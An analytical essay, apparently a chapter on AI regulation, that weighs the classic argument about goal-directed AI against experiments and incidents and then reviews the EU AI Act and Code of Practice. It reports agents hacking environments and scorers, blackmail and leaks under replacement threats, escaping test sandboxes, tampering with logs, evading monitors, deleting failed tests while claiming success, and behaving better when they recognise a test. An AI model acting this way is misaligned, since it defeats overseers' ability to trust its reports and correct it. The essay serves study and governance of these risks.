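The legal definitions mention objectives and autonomy but hardly use them to tell systems apart. Many researchers think that goals and autonomy are what could make advanced AI dangerous, and their argument has four premises:

1. A system that steers towards outcomes picks means that nobody specified.
2. The goal it learned in training may differ from the one its makers intended.
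3. Most goals give it a reason to resist correction.
4. With enough ability and access, it can do great harm.

Each of the four premises has critics, and experiments on language models now provide evidence about all of them. The results support much of the argument, but they give little reason to treat autonomy or objectives, in the legal sense, as signs of danger.

### Means that nobody specified

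Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine they cannot beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly but hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs. The experimenters had specified the outcome but had not suggested hacking as a way to reach it.

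An older argument for the first premise starts from consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Advanced systems would presumably avoid such losses, and several theorems show that a chooser who is consistent enough acts as if it maximised expected utility. But as Rohin Shah points out, maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. A perfectly consistent system might value only carrying out a fixed routine, and would then have no reason to look for new ways to achieve anything else.

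Shah is right about the theorems, but the premise doesn't depend on them. Developers train systems to get results over many steps because customers pay for results. The chess experiment is direct evidence that such systems sometimes use methods their users would reject.

AI agents may break a rule even after reading it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested persistent agents in realistic office settings, with the rules in documents they could read. In 99.1% of 1,016 violations, the agent had opened the relevant rule. In 87 of the 98 cases in a smaller, closely examined sample, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. One agent used a payment procedure after noting that the documents reserved it for payments a bank had returned.

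Agents cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule in 83% of the violations in that sample, making it the most common reason. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour. But if it is even roughly right, an agent can cause trouble by pursuing exactly the goal its user gave it, with too little regard for everything else the user wants.

### Goals that training gets wrong

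The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal even though its reward matched its designers' intention. In practice, the reward itself is often faulty. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a job. If it obeys the rules, it succeeds 40% of the time and averages 4 points. If it breaks them, it succeeds 90% of the time, but the monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 15 points. The average for breaking the rules is

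0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 6

so training favours violations. The monitor would have to catch more than a third of them to reverse this, since 0.9 × 10 − ⅓ × 15 = 4. Baum adds that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers the detection rate again. The agent then learns to treat safety rules as obstacles, when it could have treated them as evidence of what people want.

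In experiments, training has led AI agents to pursue rewards by breaking rules or neglecting their real task. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training on a task that involved a computing resource made agents do more real work, but it also sharply increased profitable violations when their permission to use the resource was restricted. In another task, where the reward depended on reported repairs, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model chase a visible payoff, such as an account balance or a performance dashboard, at the expense of its real task, even in subject areas that were not part of its training.

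One objection is that developers also train models to behave well, and that this mostly works. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Baum replies that an agent may learn to tell alignment training apart from ordinary work, and respect safety rules only in situations that resemble that training. A model could then explain a safety rule correctly when asked, yet break it while doing ordinary work.

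### Reasons to resist correction

An agent that cares only about finishing a job has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Suppose it values finishing at 1 and not finishing at 0, and expects people to shut it down early with probability 0.2. If it leaves the off-switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8. If it can raise its chance of finishing to 0.95 by disabling the switch, it will do so. The same reasoning applies whether the job is curing a disease or counting bricks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, and acquiring resources. Researchers call these *convergent instrumental goals*.

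*Instrumental Divergence* (J. Dmitri Gallow, 2024) uses decision theory to test whether having goals generally gives an agent reason to resist shutdown. It considers a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. If the agent faces a single choice between staying on and shutting down, and knows what each will lead to, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. An agent whose one desire is to count bricks resists shutdown only because that desire happens to require staying on.

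Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose that staying on would let the agent choose among three outcomes, while shutting down leads to a single fourth one. Each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers to stay on in three cases out of four. This tendency is clear, but much weaker than a rule that nearly every goal leads to resistance. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the results support fears of catastrophe only weakly at best.

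The criticism weakens the idea that machines will seize resources more than it weakens the premise about correction. Correcting a system often means retraining it to want something else, which a system biased towards preserving its desires would resist. Training also shapes the desires of real systems, so they are not random. If developers reward agents for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, they may be selecting for goals that give agents a reason to avoid interruption. They could also select against such goals by rewarding agents for accepting interruptions.

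Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such resistance in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others its plans conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some runs, for example by using blackmail or leaking documents.

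The scenarios were artificial and left the models few harmless options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary models could act this way under pressure, but its rates are a poor guide to how often they would do so in real use.

### Ability, access and harm without goals

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark hacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to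 accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The agents' goal, a high benchmark score, was trivial, but they did real damage because they were good at hacking and had found a way out of their test environments. o3 showed a similar disregard for the rules but could tamper only with a chessboard. This supports the fourth premise, at least for harm on the scale of one company. Whether such behaviour could cause a catastrophe depends on abilities and access that no incident has yet tested.

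Critics also point out that an AI system can do great harm without pursuing a goal. A program that mixes up two units in a drug dose could injure thousands of patients. A perfectly obedient model could help its user make a weapon. Neither case involves a learned goal that differs from the intended one, and a regulator who looked only for such goals would miss both.

These risks don't vary together, so a model that rarely misbehaves by itself may still be easy for someone else to turn against its user. The security company Gray Swan tests models for cheating, misuse and resistance to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated least, but Google's newest models were among the strongest against injection.

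Defenders of the argument can accept all this, since they only claim that wrong goals are one source of harm. They can add that a system pursuing a wrong goal might find another way to cause harm after one way is blocked, whereas an engineer who corrects the units in a dosing program doesn't have to worry that it will find another way to give the wrong dose.

### Is agency the root of the danger?

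Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes from agency itself. They propose building "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world from observations and answers questions with explicit degrees of uncertainty, but doesn't act to please people or bring about any outcome. Such a system could speed up research. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

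In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) also call agency the source of the behaviour seen in tests where models deceived people, protected their goals from change and resisted shutdown. They distinguish agency from intelligence, so a very capable system could have little agency. If they are right, reducing agency should make a system safer even if its abilities stay the same, but they have not yet tested this.

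The economic objection predates the proposal. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that can act and gather their own information will outperform those that only answer questions, so companies will prefer to build agents. Bengio and colleagues expect agent development to continue, which is partly why they want the guardrail.

A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A trader could ask the predictor how likely each of a hundred possible trades is to make money, have a short program carry out the best one, and repeat this every minute. The whole system would then pursue profit, even though the predictor itself has no goals. Any rule that exempted non-agentic models would have to account for what people build with them.

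The diagnosis seems strongest for resistance to correction, since a system that isn't pursuing any goal has no reason to resist being shut down. It is less convincing as a general account of misbehaviour, because in some of the experiments described below, agents that took less initiative did more harm.

### Very different rates of cheating in one legal class

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides the best comparison of current models. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

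| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Agents built on these models all count as AI systems under Article 3(1). They have the same kinds of objective and worked with comparable independence in this test, but the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Cheating rates also differ a great deal between successive models from one company, as with the two Claude Opus models.

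The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 25 scenarios, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates also vary between tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though the two tied in Gray Swan's test.

The same post reports a more worrying result from one environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also behaved better when it recognised a test,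 so a low rate of misbehaviour on a test may partly measure a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Records of real work are less alarming but still show misconduct. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests.

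### How cheating spreads

A model's cheating rate can also change completely without any change to the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that would pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

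Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

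Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. After three further rounds, 30% of agents were cheating without warnings, compared with 12% when honest agents had posted them.

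It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed here. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which a slightly older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

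In some of these experiments, the only difference between conditions was the label on a piece of code. The model, its tools and its independence from people stayed the same, so no one could have predicted the change from a definition of autonomy based on how a system is "designed to operate". An inspector who tested one agent alone would have seen only the 7% rate.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside this laboratory, in which one of the agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to get the checker to accept unproven statements. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The strength of the effect in the Hugging Face incident is uncertain. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent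 Safety Incidents*, agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents that cheat do something their instructions forbid, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of agents can produce a dangerous result even when every agent stays within its assigned task.

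In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 more, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to no more than $1,000.

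No program could achieve both. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, so even a program that treated nobody unnecessarily would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model, and repeated each combination about 30 times.

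| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 percentage point |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed an average of 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. But greater capability doesn't always widen the gap. The same model had the smallest gap on another of the team's tasks.

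Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. If they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to change any part of the program to meet them.

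These results count against the simple view that less agency is safer. The programmers had narrow tasks and kept to them, and the team became safer when one agent got a broader goal and more freedom to pursue it. But the experiment concerns harm from neglect. The same freedom could make matters worse if that agent had a goal its makers didn't intend.

### A bottling machine and an adviser

Autonomy in the legal sense is only loosely connected with alignment risk. A factory controller that fills bottles by fixed rules can run unsupervised for months. It can fail, for example by flooding the floor if a sensor sticks, but it has no alternatives to choose from, and an engineer who fits an emergency valve needn't worry that the controller will bypass it. If the manufacturer let the controller learn the best valve timing from data, it would probably become an AI system under the Act, but its alignment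 risk would hardly increase.

Suppose an AI adviser can only suggest changes to a client's pension savings, and the client must approve each one. Its developer trained it on how often clients accept its suggestions and how much they then invest in the provider's own fund. Every month it suggests moving 2% of the client's other savings into that fund, with a plausible reason each time. After 30 approvals, about 45% of those savings (1 − 0.98³⁰) have moved, though the client may never have wanted that result.

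A scale that grades autonomy by human approval ranks the adviser far below the controller, yet the adviser has learned to steer towards the wrong outcome. It steers through the client's choices, so it relies on the approval that was meant to limit it. More oversight of the same kind wouldn't help much. The client would need to see where the suggestions were leading overall, or hear from somebody who had tested what the adviser tends to recommend.

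Current models have some of the tendencies such an adviser would need. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen showed *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) at a rate of 17.0% and manipulative tactics known as "dark patterns" at 30.7%. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

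People may also be slow to blame an AI when a person carries out its instructions. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in their bank-hacking story, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. Participants judged the person to be the greater cause of the harm.

### Which properties predict misbehaviour

Having an objective predicts very little about alignment risk, because every system in these experiments had one. How strongly a system pursues its goal is more informative, but strong pursuit can mean either higher or lower risk. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, gave agents a goal at the start and then exposed them to competing pressures over long tasks. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), but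 every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from the accumulated text.

Weak adherence to the goal was a fault in that experiment, while the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules because they put the user's goal first. A regulator who capped goal-directedness might therefore get agents that forget their instructions, including those about safety. Which goal the system has learned and whether it keeps to the limits that come with that goal matter more than how goal-directed it is.

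The most useful predictor so far is *propensity*, a model's measured tendency to misbehave. It separates models that the legal definitions treat alike. But one rate from one test isn't enough, as Vaid's teams and the two results for Fable 5.2 show. Testers need to include situations where cheating gives the model an advantage, where other agents have already cheated, and where the model has no obvious sign of being tested. Training is also relevant evidence. If violations earned the model more reward in training and the developer's monitor missed most of them, there is reason to suspect the model even before anyone has caught it cheating.

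In some of the experiments, the system's surroundings mattered as much as the model. Agents behaved worse when they had shared records of accepted work or when responsibility was unclear, and better when they received warnings or when one agent was clearly responsible.

Ability and access determine how much damage misbehaviour can do. Suppose one company's agent does 10,000 jobs on a live database and cheats in 0.8% of them, while another company's agent does 100 jobs editing drafts and cheats in 50.9%. The first agent cheats 80 times and the second about 51, and the first can destroy records each time. The first agent is the greater risk, although the second cheats at more than 60 times its rate.

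Autonomy also belongs in this calculation because it affects how many violations people catch in time. If someone reviewed the first agent's changes before they took effect and stopped three-quarters of the violations, 20 would remain. It is therefore useful to know how a system is supervised if it tends to misbehave and has the access to do damage. The bottling machine has no such tendency, and the pension adviser's suggestions get past the person who is supposed to stop them.

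## What rules for advanced models and agents look at instead

Under the AI Act, providing an AI system brings few duties in itself. The heavier duties depend mainly on the use the provider intends for the system and the capability of the model inside it. American laws on advanced models start with how much computing power developers used to train them. None of these tests requires anyone to find out what goal a system has learned, although the EU's code of practice for the most capable models comes fairly close.

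### Duties that apply whatever the purpose

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices for every AI system. One ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, if people then make decisions they would not otherwise have made and significant harm is likely. Because the effect is enough, an authority does not have to answer the difficult question of what the system was trying to achieve. If an AI adviser kept steering clients into its provider's own fund, the authority could point to what happened to the clients' savings. It would still have to show that the techniques were "purposefully" manipulative, which is open to argument if the system learned them in training.

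The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes this ban and the ban on exploiting vulnerable people as particularly relevant to AI agents. It adds that developers may need to build in safeguards to avoid breaking either ban.

Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers must make sure chatbots tell users they are dealing with AI, and that AI-generated images, videos and audio must carry machine-readable marks. These duties depend on whether a system talks to people or generates content, so a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours has to identify itself as AI, but an agent that reorganises a company's servers overnight without talking to anyone does not.

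### Intended purpose as the gateway

Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes high-risk status as the gateway to the Act's most demanding requirements. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law covers and that needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also qualify if its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, essential services such as credit, and the administration of justice.

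AI agents are hard to classify this way because people can use the same agent for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, are fairly strict. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote the excluded use.

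Suppose a company sells an AI agent for general office work. Its terms of service rule out hiring decisions, but a video on its website shows the agent ranking job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the agent is high-risk. The company could avoid that classification by clearly excluding hiring and the other listed uses in all its materials. If a customer then changed the agent's purpose to ranking applicants, the customer would take on the provider's obligations.

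The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help in such a case. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A careful exclusion therefore protects the original provider in two ways, and the customer has to answer for an agent whose model it didn't train and may be unable to examine.

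Intended purpose is closest to the designer's intention in the CoinRun experiment. It is useful because it indicates where mistakes would hurt people. An error in a hiring tool, for example, can lose someone a job. The draft guidelines also account for ability indirectly, because a more capable general-purpose system has more foreseeable uses. But the test doesn't cover what the system has learned to pursue. Two hiring agents with the same purpose are both high-risk, even if one ranks applicants by skill and the other has learned to favour those who write like the current staff.

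The test also leaves out agents that could do great damage in an area that isn't on the list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent to the rules that apply to them. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk. A finance agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also does something like assess people's creditworthiness. The coding agent in the paper's table writes code, runs it and deploys it to a test environment, but it falls under transparency rules and possibly product-security law, not the high-risk duties. If such an agent deleted a customer's database, the customer would have to rely on other laws or its contract.

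### Where autonomy comes in

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk under the draft guidelines, because it can't change the system's purpose or area of use. A tool that recommends which applicants to interview is high-risk even if a recruiter checks every recommendation. This is sensible because a system that only gives advice can still steer the people who approve each of its suggestions.

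The Act exempts a system in a listed area from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Software that sorts applications by job title might qualify. A system that profiles people never does. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps that duty while simplifying registration. The exemption is more relevant here than the definition of an AI system because it comes closer to addressing how much the system influences the result.

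Once a system is high-risk, its degree of autonomy affects what the provider has to do. Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the context of use and the "level of autonomy". People must be able to interpret the system's output, decide not to use it, and interrupt the system. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European standard on risk management also requires providers to consider autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify what could go wrong.

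The amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system qualifies for the exemption if at least one unit of the same type and model was on sale in time. This is simple to apply to an ordinary machine, but an agent's provider might replace the AI model inside it every few months. The exemption could last for weeks or years, depending on whether such a replacement counts as a significant change in design. There is a strong case for counting it, because replacing the model can transform an agent's behaviour.

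### Computing power as a measure of capability

The Act regulates *general-purpose AI models* separately from AI systems. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. All providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks that could spread widely across the EU.

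Article 51 bases this status on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

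Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³), just under the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

Computing power appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas none of the methods for measuring goal-directedness can be used that early. But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one as developers find ways to achieve more with less computing. It also doesn't show how a model tends to behave. Most of the models in Gray Swan's tests are probably above the threshold, yet they cheated at very different rates.

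The threshold also stays the same when someone turns a chat model into an agent. Osmond and Jego raise this objection to the G7's guiding principles, which single out the most advanced models. In their view, a small, old model running in a loop with permission to change a database is far more of an agent than a huge model that only generates text.

The Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of these criteria. In its answer on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

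This is a rare case in which more autonomy can lead to more duties under the Act. But the annex treats autonomy and tools as features of a model, when both depend heavily on the product around it. Autonomy also depends on the user, as Anthropic found in data on its coding agent. An inspector could test a model's ability to work alone, but the model's provider can't know in advance how much freedom users will give it, especially if other companies build the agents.

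### The Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how providers can meet the duties for models with systemic risk. Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote it, and he argues elsewhere that agency itself is the source of catastrophic risk. Among European rules, this document comes closest to the concerns of alignment researchers.

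Providers that follow the Code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it names include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour".

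The Code divides the sources of risk into what a model can do (*capabilities*), what it tends to do (*propensities*) and what its surroundings allow it to do (*affordances*). The table matches some of the Code's entries to ideas from the technical accounts.

| Entry in the Code | Kind of source | Closest technical idea |
|---|---|---|
| operating autonomously | capability | success on long tasks without help |
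| long-horizon planning | capability | internal search through possible plans |
| ability to "evade human oversight" | capability | means of resisting correction |
| "misalignment with human intent" | propensity | learned goal that differs from the intended one |
| "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes of goal, "power-seeking" | propensity | goal-directedness and convergent instrumental goals |
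| "lawlessness" | propensity | breaking rules in pursuit of a goal |
| "colluding" with other AI | propensity | cheating that spreads between agents |
| access to tools | affordance | access, which limits the possible damage |
| level of human oversight | affordance | autonomy in the legal sense |

The rules cover autonomy in two senses: a model's ability to work alone and the amount of supervision people provide. The legal definition of an AI system combines the two. A provider that separates them can recognise that a model able to work alone for a day is less dangerous if a person reviews each change it makes.

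The entry on "goal-pursuing" is the weakest in the table, because the Code gives no measure for it. Customers want agents to pursue goals, and an agent that drifts from its instructions can also cause harm. A provider could test for goal pursuit with a method like that of Everitt and colleagues, which measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a given goal, but a high score would not show whether the goal was the right one. The entry on "misalignment with human intent" is more useful for alignment, and assessing it requires a statement of that intent to compare with the model's behaviour.

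The Code asks for such a statement by requiring providers to describe how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from the Oxford research organisation GovAI, proposes criteria for judging these descriptions. One criterion is whether the description covers conflicts between a user's instructions and text from outside sources, where attackers can plant commands. Another is whether the provider has included the standing instructions for all its own products, and whether outsiders have extracted instructions that differ from the ones it submitted. A regulator could then compare the stated intent with test results, much as Langosco and colleagues compared the intended goal in CoinRun with where the agent went when they moved the coin.

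Testing under the Code has to resemble real use. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that evaluations must be open-ended and include cases where a model has tools and works as part of a larger system. Outside evaluators take part, and providers have to collect information such as incident reports. Providers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of their tests and for future improvements. If the risk is not acceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and assessed it again.

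The decision to release a model depends more on its capabilities than on its propensities, because providers set risk tiers mainly by what a model can do. This makes sense because a model that can't write a working cyberattack is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies, whereas a low rate of misbehaviour in tests may only mean that the model recognised the tests. But two models in the same tier can differ greatly in how often they cheat. If providers based their tiers only on capabilities, propensities would have little influence on the decision to release a model, even though they are the most useful predictor of misbehaviour.

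### How binding the Code is

The Code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they meet their duties. Under Recital 41 of the amending regulation, such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although providers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the Code gives that presumption, which would require the regulator to prove a breach. Only official European standards create the presumption. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models.

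The duties are binding whether or not a provider follows the Code. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Xinhua reports that the risks providers of the most advanced models must address include loss of human control. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including, according to the law firm BCLP, two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

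The amendments also make it easier to investigate the internal workings of some systems. If one company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office generally supervises that system. It can order the operator to provide access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data, and it can inspect the company's premises. Fines for delay can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day. An investigator could use these powers to preserve the exact version of an agent after an incident, which any study of its internal activity would need. But national authorities usually supervise agents built on another company's model, and they may find it harder to examine the model.

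### AI agents under the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't define AI agents. In what it calls preliminary views, the European Commission says that people use the term inconsistently, but that there is broad agreement that an agent can take in information from its environment and act on that information in ways that may affect the environment. A thermostat would fit this description, which is close to Russell and Norvig's textbook definition.

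The Commission's position is that agents don't need a new legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the existing rules for models and systems both apply. If an agent's provider has bought the model from another company, each company has its own obligations.

Nannini and colleagues agree with the Commission and argue that an AI agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that never asks. Agents can influence their environment through tools. Nannini and colleagues also count memory and adjustment to feedback as "adaptiveness after deployment", which is more debatable but doesn't affect the conclusion, because adaptiveness is optional. They regard the lack of a special category for agents as deliberate,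 because a definition based on what systems do should last longer than one tied to a particular way of building them.

They are less optimistic about compliance, and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Part of the problem is the rule on "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment after a large enough unplanned change to a system. An agent that accumulates memories might handle complaints quite differently after six months, without any single update that anyone could identify as the change. They advise listing every external action the agent can take, the systems and data it can reach, and the people it affects. That list would help show what the agent can access and what damage it could do, but not whether it tends to misuse its access.

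Nannini and colleagues also set aside the idea of a system that changes its own goals without outside control, calling it "the domain of science fiction". This is reasonable if they mean a machine that deliberately chooses a new purpose, but alignment risk doesn't require such a machine, as the CoinRun agent showed.

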